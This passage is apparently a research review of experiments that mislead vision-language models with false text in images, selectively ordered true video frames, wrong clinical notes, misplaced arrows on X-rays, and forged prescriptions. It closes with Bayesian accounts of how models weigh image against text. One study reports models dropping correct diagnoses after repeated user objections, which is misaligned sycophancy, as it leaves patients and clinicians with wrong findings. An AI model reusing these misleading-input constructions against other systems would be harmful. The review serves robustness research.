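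A capable model can dismiss a word on a sticky note because the word has nothing to do with the object the note is stuck to. Street signs and shop names are harder to dismiss when a model must work out where a photograph was taken, because they are usually good evidence. *SIGNPOST-BENCH* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on this task. Even genuine text can mislead, as in a photograph from Holland, Michigan, where the signs may suggest the Netherlands but the surroundings look North American.

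The researchers selected 5,111 photographs with readable text from two web photo collections and from Google and Baidu street views. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose up to three pieces of text in each photograph and wrote replacements. An image-editing model then erased the text or drew the replacements in its place. The new text was fully readable in 105 of the 120 edited pictures checked, and the rest of the scene had little damage.

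Twenty VLMs from seven companies had to give the latitude and longitude of every version. If d is the distance in kilometres between the answer and the true location, the score is

location score = 100 · exp(−0.005 · d)

An exact answer scores 100, an answer 138 km away scores about 50, and one 1,000 km away scores less than 1. To isolate the effect of the new text, Li and colleagues also compared each edited picture with the version whose text they had erased:

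text bias = d(edited text) − d(erased text)

The table gives averages over the 20 models.

| Version | Text in the scene | Location score | Text bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Genuine text | 47.1 | – |
| Blank | Erased | 37.7 | – |
| Similar | New text that suits the true location | 44.4 | −379 km |
| Random | Unrelated text | 30.7 | +959 km |
| Adversarial | A real place on another continent | 29.9 | +1,577 km |

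The median error rose from 282 km with genuine text to 1,347 km with false place names. This comparison overstates the effect of the false names, because replacing the genuine text also removes true information. Erasing the text alone accounted for 9.4 of the 17.2 points that the models lost.

Unrelated text lowered the location score almost as much as false place names did. But the unrelated text wasn't a neutral control, because the researchers had told Gemini to write it in a different language or script. A shop sign in an unexpected script is a clue to location even if it names no place.

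The trap-fit rate, the share of answers within 50 km of the false place, is better evidence that models follow the false text. An answer is unlikely to be that close by chance, since the false place is on another continent. Li and colleagues could calculate the rate only for the third of photographs whose false text matched a location on a map. In one street view, Gemini 2.5 Flash's answer was 41 km off when the Lonsdale Street sign was blank. When the sign read "Rue de Rivoli", the model placed the scene in Paris, nearly 17,000 km away.

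| Model | Score, genuine text | Score, text erased | Score, false place | Trap-fit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.0 | 50.2 | 44.4 | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.9 | 49.2 | 43.8 | 6.7% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 61.0 | 49.0 | 39.0 | 15.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7 | 45.7 | 37.0 | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 34.5 | 11.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 42.8 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 16.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 38.9 | 34.2 | 29.0 | 9.6% |
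| Grok 4 | 38.2 | 27.1 | 17.9 | 19.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.5 | 20.7 | 12.8 | 20.1% |

On average, every model's answers moved towards the false places. Only 45% to 61% of answers moved closer, depending on the model, so a smaller number of very large shifts accounts for much of the average. Models that were better at the task were not always harder to mislead. Seed 2.0 Pro located the original photographs almost as well as the best Gemini models, but its answers were near the false place about twice as often. The larger Qwen3-VL model did worse than the smaller one when the signs were false.

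### Noticing a conflict and answering well

The location prompt allowed only coordinates as an answer, so a model that detected a suspicious sign could not report it. Li and colleagues therefore ran separate tests of conflict detection on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

In one test, the models described the scene and the text and judged whether the two were consistent, without having to locate the photograph. In another, they named the country the scene suggested, the country the text suggested and the source they trusted, and gave a final answer. The researchers counted a case as text-dominated if the model trusted the text over the scene. They also added a consistency judgment to the original location task, with and without a warning about conflicts.

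| Measure, on pictures with false place names | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts flagged, consistency question only | 35.2% | 13.9% |
| Text-dominated country answers | 37.7% | 56.8% |
| Conflicts flagged during the location task | 14.2% | 32.8% |
| Conflicts flagged during the location task, with a warning | 49.0% | 19.3% |

Gemini looks like the more careful model on the consistency and country questions, but the order reverses in the location task without a warning. The detection rate therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model. These figures cover only edited pictures, so they don't show how often either model would wrongly flag a genuine sign.

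Flagging more conflicts didn't lead to more accurate locations. With the warning, Gemini flagged over three times as many conflicts, yet its location score fell from 38.3 to 37.3. GPT-4o-mini flagged fewer, and its score rose from 15.1 to 18.7. The warning could still greatly improve the answer for a single picture. After an edit put "Bondi Removals" on a truck in Virginia, Gemini reported no conflict and answered Sydney. With the warning, it flagged the mismatch and gave a location within 6 km of the right one.

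### Authentic pictures that suggest a false story

A picture can mislead without any false text in it. *VisualMontage* (Hu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a flood rescue in which one photograph shows residents waiting and another shows a boat leaving. Posted without the pictures of the evacuation in between, the two photographs suggest that the rescuers abandoned the residents.

The researchers took frames at regular intervals from 61 videos on subjects including emergency response, rocket launches and sports training, as well as short films. They wrote 544 claims that the full videos contradict, such as a claim that an accident occurred during a launch. For each claim, a group of AI agents planned a misleading story, then chose and ordered 5 to 12 items from the video to suggest it. The result looked like a series of social-media posts from different people, each with a picture,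 a caption or both. The agents couldn't alter the pictures, and each caption had to be true of its own frame.

Twelve VLMs then received the same posts and could accept the claim, reject it or decline to decide. The agents wrote the posts without access to the models' answers. The table shows how often the models accepted the false claim, with three controls.

| What the model received | Proprietary models | Open-weight models |
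|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Frames from the whole video, in order | 7.6% | 9.0% |
| Frames from the whole video, shuffled | 7.9% | 8.5% |
| The selected and ordered posts | 61.9% | 68.7% |

The models rarely accepted the claims without the posts, or when given a fair sample of the whole video. These controls can't separate the effect of selecting frames from the effect of ordering them, because the samples contain different frames from those in the posts. But shuffling the samples made almost no difference, which suggests that leaving out the contradicting frames matters a good deal.

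Claude Haiku 5.5 checked afterwards that the captions were true and that no single post gave much support to the false claim. About 93% of the sets passed. Counting only successes from those sets lowers the averages slightly, to 56.9% and 63.3%. The check supports the claim that the effect comes from the combination of posts, although a post that hardly influences Claude Haiku might influence another model more.

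Unlike in the other experiments, the input here may contain no contradiction to detect, because the agents left out the frames with the contradicting evidence. A careful model can still answer that the posts are inconclusive, but it can't determine what happened from them alone.

### Why trusting the image is not enough

An instruction to trust the image over the text can help when the false claim is in a caption, but it gives no guidance when the claim is in the image itself, such as on a street sign or in a misplaced arrow on a radiograph. In SIGNPOST-Bench, erasing the genuine text from images lowered every model's location score, so telling models to ignore all writing in pictures could also make them less accurate.

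The defence in *Dyslexify* (2025) suppresses reading in CLIP by targeting between 4.5% and 10.1% of the attention heads, depending on the version. The paper reports that the resulting models are unsuitable for tasks that require reading, and recommends them only where false text is a greater danger than the loss of reading.

*Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) uses a self-driving car to illustrate the drawback of ignoring all text. The car should ignore a misleading word when deciding whether it can proceed, but it still has to read the speed limit. The researchers added false words to photographs and asked models either to identify an object or to read genuine text in the scene. They then fine-tuned models on 16,000 examples, using either object questions alone, for which the added word was always misleading, or a mix of object and reading questions.

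| Model | Training | Object question, false word added | Reading question, no word added | Reading question, false word added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | None | 68.3% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
| | Objects only | 97.6% | 15.3% | 12.0% |
| | Mixed | 97.0% | 53.2% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| | Objects only | 98.7% | 68.5% | 60.9% |
| | Mixed | 98.7% | 84.1% | 85.1% |

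Training on extra examples, as Sutskever suggested, protects a model against false labels, but the choice of examples determines whether the model can still read. LLaVA-1.5-13B lost nearly three-quarters of its reading accuracy when trained on objects alone. Mixed training protected it almost as well and preserved most or all of its reading accuracy.

The object scores probably overstate how well both kinds of training work. After either one, Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly better with a false word in the picture than without one. The false word was always one of the wrong options, so the model may have learned to rule out whichever option it could read. The questions also make it fairly easy to tell whether to read the text or ignore it, as with "What number is on the sign?" A question like "Where was this photograph taken?" is harder because it doesn't indicate whether the sign is genuine.

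An image-first rule could even be harmful against VisualMontage. In a test on 38 aerospace claims, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted 63.7% of the false claims when it saw the full posts and 72.1% when it saw only the pictures. Hu and colleagues suggest that true captions limit the false connections a model can draw between pictures.

Checking pictures one at a time for signs of deception didn't work either. In a test on sports videos, Claude Haiku 5.5 did no better than chance at telling misleading sets from honest ones this way. When it examined the whole sequence, it caught 21% of the misleading sets and wrongly flagged 10% of the honest ones. Hu and colleagues propose tracing posts back to their original sources, which could recover the missing frames, but they haven't tested this defence.

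## Chest X-rays read alongside a wrong report or note

Radiologists are usually told why a chest X-ray was ordered, and they often have the patient's earlier X-rays and reports. A VLM that helps read X-rays may receive the same material, some of it out of date, mistaken or about another patient. In *MC-CXR*, Lee, Kim and Choi (2026) tested how often such context makes a model abandon a correct reading. Misleading text and misleading images both did so often, but only the text regularly led models to one particular wrong finding.

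### Why radiologists need the context

Clinical context, like retrieved passages, is too useful for a model to ignore. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies of moderate quality and concluded that clinical information makes radiologists more accurate. In one study, seven readers judged limb injuries correctly 72% of the time when given a rough description such as "injured hand", and 80% of the time when they knew exactly where it hurt.

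The review also gives examples of harm from clinical information. In a study of chest X-rays, a history that hinted at the abnormality raised the share of abnormalities that doctors detected from 38% to 84%, but all nine of their false alarms were for abnormalities the history had suggested. In a study of CT scans, the request contained wrong information in five cases, and knowing that information made the report less accurate in three of them.

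Giving a model reports from other cases can improve or worsen its reading of an X-ray, depending on whether those reports are relevant. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, had LLaVA-1.5 write reports on 100 chest X-rays and scored the findings with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and invented findings. The model scored 0.20 with the image alone, 0.40 with relevant reports from other cases, and 0.04 with mismatched ones.

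### How MC-CXR builds a conflict

Lee, Kim and Choi took their cases from MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of hospital chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports. They kept X-rays whose reports had been automatically labelled as showing one clear abnormality or none. A radiologist on the team then checked the labels to confirm the true finding, X, and changed 26 of the 240. For each case, the radiologist also chose a false finding, Y, that had to be clinically plausible and absent from the report.

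Each X-ray appears alone and with up to ten pieces of context, five reliable and five misleading.

| Context | Reliable version | Misleading version |
|---|---|---|
| Indication (the reason for the X-ray) | The original | Rewritten to suggest Y |
| Prior report | The patient's own | Rewritten to suggest Y |
| Preliminary note | Drawn from the report on this X-ray | Rewritten to suggest Y |
| Prior X-ray | The patient's own | Another patient's, labelled with Y |
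| Arrow on the X-ray | Points at the abnormality | Points somewhere else |

The radiologist wrote the misleading texts and left details such as the side of the body and severity unchanged. Arrows were possible in only some cases (163 reliable and 199 misleading), so the benchmark has 9 × 240 + 163 + 199 = 2,522 instances.

The models had to choose one of 12 labels, including pneumonia, pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), fracture and "no finding". They answered with a single letter and had no option to express uncertainty. The commercial models ran with minimal reasoning.

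### Two rates

Lee and colleagues calculate a switch-to-wrong rate for each kind of context, with the image-only answers as the baseline:

switch-to-wrong rate = (answers right at baseline and wrong with context) / (answers right at baseline)

For misleading context, the context-aligned error rate then measures how many of those errors give the false finding:

context-aligned error rate = (switched answers that give Y) / (all switched answers)

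Suppose an X-ray shows a pleural effusion and the false note suggests pneumonia. A model that answers "pleural effusion" from the image and "pneumonia" after reading the note has switched, and its error is context-aligned. If it answers "fracture" after reading the note, it has still switched, but the error isn't context-aligned. If it had answered "fracture" from the image alone, the case would count towards neither rate.

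GPT-5.5 answered 73 of the 240 cases correctly at baseline. In a later run with the false notes, it answered 56 of those 73 cases incorrectly, a switch-to-wrong rate of 77%.

### Disturbance and direction

The table gives averages over ten models.

| Context | Switched, reliable version | Switched, misleading version | Switched answers that gave Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indication | 31.3% | 45.6% | 64.2% |
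| Prior report | 28.1% | 60.9% | 64.7% |
| Preliminary note | 13.3% | 78.1% | 85.3% |
| Prior X-ray | 29.2% | 35.7% | 18.0% |
| Arrow | 42.4% | 61.7% | 16.5% |

A misplaced arrow changed about as many correct answers as a false prior report, but the new answers matched the false finding much less often when the misleading cue was in the image. Across all the models, 713 of the 956 answers that switched because of misleading text gave the false finding (74.6%), compared with 78 of 443 for misleading images (17.6%). Random errors among the 11 wrong labels would match the false finding about 9% of the time, and it was already a plausible choice. So misleading images mostly caused errors without leading the models to a particular answer, while misleading text usually led them to the false finding. Combining how often correct answers changed with how often they changed to the false finding, false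 notes turned about two-thirds of correct answers into that finding, and arrows only about a tenth.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the models trust text more than images. A rewritten note can indicate a disease more clearly than an arrow, which only marks a place. Another patient's X-ray can suggest pneumonia only if the model recognises it there, and these models recognised few findings in any X-ray. Lee and colleagues checked that the misleading images suited Y, but didn't test how well anyone could identify Y from them alone.

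The correct answers were fragile even when the added context was reliable. Another patient's X-ray changed only 6.5 points more of the correct answers than the patient's own X-ray did, so most of those changes have little to do with false information. Some of the reliable context may not have matched the image either, because a genuine earlier report describes the patient's lungs at the time it was written. The preliminary note avoids this problem because its reliable version came from the report on the same X-ray. It also has by far the largest difference between the reliable and false versions, at 65 points, and is the best evidence in MC-CXR that false text overrides correct answers.

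### Commercial and medical models

The next table gives accuracy over all 240 cases, whether or not the model was right at baseline. The last column again covers only answers that switched.

| Model | Image only | True note | False indication | False prior report | False note | Switched answers matching the false note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 70.8% | 27.9% | 15.4% | 10.8% | 87.5% |
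| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21.2% | 66.2% | 20.4% | 11.2% | 11.7% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28.3% | 68.8% | 25.8% | 21.7% | 10.4% | 88.5% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 31.7% | 64.6% | 17.9% | 13.3% | 12.1% | 83.9% |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 35.8% | 58.8% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 20.4% | 85.7% |

The last two models are small open ones with medical training. False notes lowered their accuracy by 17.5 points on average, the largest drop of any group, and Lee and colleagues conclude from this that medical training gives no protection. But these models also started with the highest accuracy and lost a smaller share of it, about half, compared with 59% for the three commercial models and 69% for the five general open ones. NV-Reason-CXR-3B was the most accurate of all ten models with each kind of false text.

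The false indications barely changed the commercial models' accuracy, but the models still switched many of their answers. Accuracy can stay about the same when a model loses some correct answers and gains others by chance. The switch-to-wrong rate counts only the answers that changed from correct to wrong.

### How much a correct first answer is worth

Image-only accuracy ranged from 8.3% to 35.8%. Llama-3.2-11B scored 8.3%, the same as random guessing among 12 labels, so the 20 correct answers used to calculate its switch rates could have been luck. Even the best model had only 86 correct answers.

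Lucky guesses can't explain the whole effect, though. If GPT-5.5 recognised some findings and guessed evenly among the labels for the rest, about 15 of its 73 correct answers were lucky. Even if all 15 were among the 56 it got wrong in the later run, the model still changed 41 of the 58 answers that weren't lucky. The difference between text and images also stays at about 56 points when the weakest models are left out.

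An answer can be correct without depending on the X-ray. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026) tested eight open systems on yes-or-no questions without a report. Four used the image, but even these kept about half of their correct answers when the researchers swapped the X-ray for one with the opposite label.

The labels add some uncertainty because some overlap. MC-CXR lists pneumonia, consolidation and lung opacity as separate options, but pneumonia often appears as consolidation, which is a kind of lung opacity. A second radiologist reviewed 51 cases and confirmed the true finding in 43. The rewritten indications and prior reports pointed to Y in all 51, as intended.

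### When the text decides the answer

Models do better when they only have to say whether an X-ray is normal. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, gave eight models this task with 1,000 X-rays, half of them normal. With the patient's own clinical text, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were both right 83% of the time. With text from a patient who had the opposite diagnosis, they were right 18% and 17% of the time, so at least three-quarters of their correct answers became wrong. When the researchers kept the text and swapped the X-ray, both models still gave the original patient's diagnosis 82% of the time.

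This effect is stronger than most of those in MC-CXR, but relying on the text was sensible here. GPT-5 scored 83% from the text alone and 67% from the image alone, and a model with no reason to suspect a mix-up should follow the more informative source. The experiment still shows that GPT-5 would miss most mix-ups of this kind.

Both commercial models were much better at disregarding unrelated text. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented earlier reports, mostly about other body parts such as the knee or the brain. Accuracy fell from 86% to 84% for GPT-5, from 86% to 85% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 79% to 66% for LLaVA-1.5.

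Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *ModaLens*, measured how much a report reduces the influence of the X-ray. They gave MedGemma-27B 3,199 X-rays with 14 questions about each, then swapped the X-ray and kept everything else the same. The answer changed in 20.9% of trials without a report and in 4.3% with one. Nearly all the replacements came from the same patient as the original, so many answers had no reason to change, with or without a report.

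### Instructions and training

Lee and colleagues retested GPT-5.5 with two new instructions on the 73 cases it had answered correctly. Naming the X-ray as the main evidence made no clear difference. Telling the model to prefer the image when the context contradicted it reduced how often the model switched answers, from 54.8% to 37.0% with false prior reports and from 76.7% to 41.1% with false notes. They didn't repeat the test with reliable context, so the model may have relied less on all text, not just false text.

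Restrepo and colleagues also found that an instruction to prioritise the image had no meaningful effect, and Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues found the same for a warning that the report might be wrong. The useful part may be the rule about what to do when the image and text conflict. Such a rule isn't enough for every model. In Lai and Huang's test of unusual pictures, GPT-5.1 received one and still followed most of the false text.

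Training may work better. In *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*, Zhao, Rao and colleagues (2026) built Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies. Its training data included examples of correcting a false assumption in the user's question. They tested it on 320 scans that radiologists had reported as normal, and counted a response as a success if it didn't assert a significant abnormality.

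| Prompt | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 96.1% | 87.7% |
| Assumes an abnormality | 95.6% | 64.1% |
| Assumes an abnormality in a named place | 97.3% | 51.4% |

On 246 scans showing a brain tumour or a stroke, the researchers put either the right or a wrong diagnosis in the prompt. Neuro-VL's success rate fell from 95.1% with the right diagnosis to 90.2% with the wrong one, and GPT-5.4's fell from 99.6% to 44.5%. This second test overstates the harm of a wrong diagnosis, because a prompt with the right diagnosis gives the answer away. Neither test shows whether the corrective examples or the million studies made Neuro-VL resistant.

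### A forged prescription

A user can also present false evidence while arguing with a model. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough*, Ahmed, Biswas and colleagues (2026) asked four small open models yes-or-no questions about medical scans, then had a user insist on the opposite answer for up to ten turns. In half of the conversations, the user attached an image of a crudely faked prescription with the wrong answer in its "Diagnosis" field. The models abandoned 80.1% of their correct answers, usually after the first or second objection.

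The prescription had opposite effects on two models from the same family. When the user claimed no authority, Qwen2.5-VL-7B abandoned 89.6% of its correct answers with the prescription, up from 45.9% without it. When the user cited specialists, Qwen3-VL-8B abandoned 50.9% with the prescription, down from 77.7%, apparently because the odd document made the model check the scan again.

In 915 conversations, a model at first rejected the prescription and kept its correct answer, but in 40% of these it later abandoned that answer. Some replies contradicted themselves. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "No" to a question about a scan of two kidneys, then explained that the prescription couldn't override the scan, which clearly showed both. Its written reasoning was correct despite the wrong answer, whereas Islam and colleagues found that in larger reasoning models the reasoning usually followed the misleading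 context too.

### Doctors and wrong advice

MC-CXR has no human comparison, but other experiments have given radiologists false information. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists 90 chest X-rays, first without help and later with results that supposedly came from an AI program. The researchers had made up the results, 12 of them deliberately wrong. On four X-rays of lung cancer that were labeled normal, the share of readings that missed the cancer rose from 2.7% to between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on how the result was presented. On eight X-rays without cancer that were labeled abnormal, the share of readings that led to an unnecessary request for a follow-up scan rose from 51.4% to at least 80.5%. The analysis included only five radiologists, so the missed-cancer figures are based on 20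 readings per condition.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes a larger study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from another pretend AI program. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Expertise helped somewhat, as it may have helped the medical models in MC-CXR.

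Radiologists also use the term "satisfaction of report" for relying too heavily on an earlier report's diagnosis. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* recommends reading the images and reaching a diagnosis before looking at previous reports. The evidence on timing is mixed, however. In one study in the review by Castillo and colleagues, a patient's history improved doctors' accuracy when they received it before viewing the X-ray, but not when they received it afterwards.

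### Looking at the scan first

The same advice can backfire with a model. In *Same Evidence, Different Verdicts*, Avelar (2026) asked VLMs to compare two sets of CT images of the same chest and reject the pair if either set had a part missing. The header, which is the summary data that accompanies a scan, falsely reported a defective pair as complete. The model received this header either with the image or after it had answered from the image. The table covers only defects that the model had detected from the image alone, and shows how often it then accepted the pair.

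| Model | Header with the image | Header after the answer | Header after the answer, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 91% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 21% | 0% |
| Nemotron-3.5-VL | 43% | 100% | 1% |

These figures come from images that showed missing parts as black gaps. When the gaps were harder to see and the header came second, Sonnet accepted 74% of the defective pairs.

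A request to confirm the decision reversed none of 1,072 correct refusals, so the models weren't just giving in to a second question. The two Claude models followed whichever source came last, the header or the image. When they received the false header first and the image second, they corrected at least 98% of the errors that the header had caused.

When Avelar paired an intact scan with a header that falsely reported a missing part, all three models refused every pair. Given both sources, the models mostly refused if the scan or the header indicated a problem, so the low rates in the first column don't show that they relied on the image either.

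The warning said that the header might be wrong and that the model should trust the image if the two disagreed. Lai and Huang's remedy includes a similar rule and also has the model look at the image before reading the text. Without such a rule, the model reached a correct answer by looking first but then discarded it. Even with the warning, when a later header falsely reported a missing part, Haiku refused at least 95% of the intact scans it had previously accepted.

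## Predicting which source a model will follow

Experiments so far have produced conflicting results about which source VLMs favour. Deng and colleagues reported blind faith in text, but in other tests some models favoured the image or switched between sources depending on the task. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, point out that research on human perception followed a similar course. Psychologists first thought that one sense dominates another, as when a voice seems to come from a moving mouth that isn't producing it. Later experiments found that blurring what people saw could change which sense dominated. People seem to weigh each sense by how reliable it is at the time, and a VLM might do the same with images and text.

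### Relative uncertainty

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Modalities Conflict*, looked more closely at the link that Deng and colleagues had found between a model's certainty and its choice of source. They paired images of coloured shapes with texts that gave the target shape a different colour, and varied how hard each source was to interpret. The image might show a red square alone, or it might show the square small, partly covered and surrounded by other shapes. The text might say that the square is blue, or that it is the same colour as a morpho butterfly's wings.

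The researchers measured uncertainty by entropy. If p(y) is the probability that the model gives to token y as its answer, then

H = −Σ p(y) · log p(y)

H is close to 0 when one token has nearly all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more tokens. With H(text) for the answer from the text alone and H(image) for the answer from the image alone, the relative uncertainty is

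ΔH = 2 · (H(text) − H(image)) / (H(text) + H(image))

This value runs from −2 to 2 and is negative when the model is more certain of the text than of the image. For example, entropies of 0.2 for the text and 0.6 for the image give −1.

In all six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen families, the share of answers that followed the text fell steadily as ΔH rose. The balance point, the value of ΔH at which a model followed each source half the time, was near zero or above for the LLaVA models and negative for the Qwen models. A Qwen model therefore followed the text at least half the time only when the text was clearly easier than the image.

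Ranking models by balance point can reverse a ranking based on raw counts. Qwen2-VL followed the image more often than Qwen2.5-VL did, but Qwen2.5-VL had the more negative balance point, which indicates a stronger preference for images. Qwen2-VL's count was higher because more of the pictures were easier for it than their texts.

Zhang and colleagues also extracted the answer that each layer of the network would have given. Near the balance point, the leading answer in LLaVA-1.6-7B switched between the two sources an average of 1.43 times across its layers, compared with 0.71 times when one source was clearly easier.

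Relative uncertainty has two limits as an explanation. First, it leaves out how uncertain the model is about each source, so entropies of 0.01 and 0.03 give the same −1 as entropies of 0.5 and 1.5. Second, we can't tell from a steadily falling curve how the model reaches its answer, because the model could be always following the surer source or combining the two.

### Blurring the picture and scrambling the text

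Barua and colleagues tried to tell these possibilities apart using 2,765 questions whose image and text support different answers. They took 1,000 questions about scanned documents and 1,000 about everyday photographs from Deng and colleagues' test, along with its false descriptions. The other 765 are based on RealworldQA, a collection of real-world scenes, and Gemini 3 Flash wrote their conflicting text. In one case, the photograph shows a blue sky and the text describes it as overcast and grey. The researchers count neither answer as correct because they want only to predict which one the model will choose.

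They then weakened each source separately, blurring the image at five strengths and replacing 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the words in the text with random ones. Including the undamaged versions, this gives 6 × 6 = 36 combinations for every question.

Four open models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash) all relied more on the text as the image got blurrier and more on the image as the text got more scrambled. How quickly they shifted depended on the material. The mildest blur switched Qwen3.5-4B from the image to the text on scanned documents, where the answer is often in small print, but the shift was more gradual on photographs.

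### From single-source answers to a joint prediction

The researchers express a model's preference as log-odds. If the model gives the text's answer a probability of 80% and the image's answer 20%, the odds are 4 to 1 and the log-odds are log 4, or about 1.39. A score of 0 means an even split, a positive score favours the text's answer, and a negative one favours the image's. A score S converts back into the probability of the text's answer by

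P = 1 / (1 + e^(−S))

S is measured four times for each question: with the question alone, with the text added, with the image added, and with both. The first score is the prior, π, which shows the answer the model leans towards before it has any evidence. The aim is to predict the fourth score from the other three.

1. By Bayes' rule, the score with both sources is the prior plus the joint evidence:

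   S(both) = π + log [ P(text, image | text's answer) / P(text, image | image's answer) ]

2. Assume that the model treats the two sources as independent once the answer is fixed, so that P(text, image | answer) = P(text | answer) · P(image | answer). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the joint evidence splits into text evidence E(text) and image evidence E(image):

   S(both) = π + E(text) + E(image)

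3. Nobody can observe E(text) directly, but Bayes' rule also applies when the model has only the text. Then S(text) = π + E(text), so E(text) = S(text) − π. In the same way, E(image) = S(image) − π.

4. A real model may count one source for more than the other, so each gets a weight:

   S(both) = π + w(text) · E(text) + w(image) · E(image)

Step 2 treats the two sources as independent, which would be a poor assumption if, for instance, a model read the picture differently after reading the caption. The researchers fit only the weights in step 4 to the model's behaviour with both sources. Everything else comes from single-source answers.

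Suppose the text evidence is 4, the image evidence is −2.5, the prior is 0, and the weights are 0.65 for text and 1 for the image. The joint score is 0.65 × 4 − 2.5 = 0.1, which gives the text's answer a probability of about 52%. The model is slightly more likely to follow the text, even though the image has the larger weight. If blur then reduces the image evidence to −1, the score rises to 1.6 and the probability of the text's answer rises to about 83%.

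With no text present, the same blur would lower the image's answer only from 92% to 73%, and it would still be the most likely answer. Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Modality Preference*, found this pattern in Qwen3-VL-8B. When the model saw only the images, blurring them lowered its accuracy from 85.4% to 65.1%. When a conflicting text came with each image, blurring lowered the share of answers matching the image from 47.3% to 3.2%.

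### How well the rule predicts

Barua and colleagues fitted the two weights on questions with at most one damaged source and tested them on new questions with both sources damaged. They report R², the share of the variation in the observed scores that a rule accounts for, where 1 is perfect. The table compares their rule (third row) with four others.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
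|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the more confident source | 0.609 | 0.452 | 0.472 | 0.592 |
| Add the evidence, both weights fixed at 1 | 0.717 | 0.477 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Add the evidence with fitted weights | 0.852 | 0.800 | 0.692 | 0.860 |
| Also let each source change the other's weight | 0.851 | 0.801 | 0.690 | 0.860 |
| Also fit a weight for the prior and a constant | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.690 | 0.866 |

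The rule in the fourth row tests the independence assumption. It should predict better if the model's use of the text depends on what the image shows, but it doesn't.

The first comparison in the table is not quite fair, because the rule of following the more confident source has no fitted weights. It is fairer to compare it with the second rule, which has none either. The second rule does better by only 0.03 to 0.11, and on RealworldQA it does worse in three of the four models. A random forest provides better evidence that the models combine their sources. This flexible method could have learned to switch between sources at a threshold, but training one on the same measurements improved R² by at most 0.015.

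The weights also carried over to new kinds of damage. The researchers blacked out part of the image instead of blurring it, and replaced the random words with fluent passages that supported the answer less and less. One series of passages described a brand name on a pair of skis as clearly visible, then as faintly visible, and finally replaced it with a mention of well-known French sports gear. Weights fitted to the blurred and scrambled material predicted the new preferences almost as well as weights fitted to the new material, with R² at most 0.021 lower. Three larger models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, gave similar results.

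These scores compare two answers that the researchers supply, and a model might write neither. The scores can also depend on capitalization. Gemma3 might answer "No" while giving almost no probability to "no", so the researchers had to begin its replies for it. When the four models could reason before choosing between the two answers, their choices matched the sign of the score in 75% to 82% of the cases where the order of the options made no difference. For the third of cases with the strongest scores, they matched 82% to 94% of the time.

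### Why the text so often wins

When the prior is near zero, the model follows the text if w(text) · E(text) is larger in magnitude than w(image) · E(image). This can happen because the model gives text more weight or because the text supplies more evidence. The next table separates these two causes. Each column gives the text's value divided by the image's, with evidence averaged over undamaged questions.

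| Model | Weight, documents | Weight, photographs | Weight, RealworldQA | Evidence, documents | Evidence, photographs | Evidence, RealworldQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 1.06 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 1.36 | 1.40 | 2.66 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.44 | 2.03 | 2.88 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.96 | 1.04 | 1.27 | 1.58 | 1.41 | 3.77 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 1.86 | 2.83 | 3.07 |

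The text supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image in every case, but two of the four models gave the image more weight throughout. Multiplying the text-to-image ratio of evidence by the text-to-image ratio of weights shows which source contributes more to the joint score. The product is above 1, meaning the text contributes more, in 11 of the 12 cases. For Qwen3.5-4B, it is 0.95 on documents, 1.14 on photographs and 1.94 on RealworldQA, and the model's preference for the text grew in the same order. Most of the apparent uncritical reliance on text here therefore occurs because the text states its answer outright, while the model has to interpret the image.

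Misread images and wrong labels may account for some of the gap in evidence, since each one lowers the average image evidence. Given the image alone, the models favoured the answer it was supposed to support in only 69% to 91% of cases, compared with 92% to 96% for the text.

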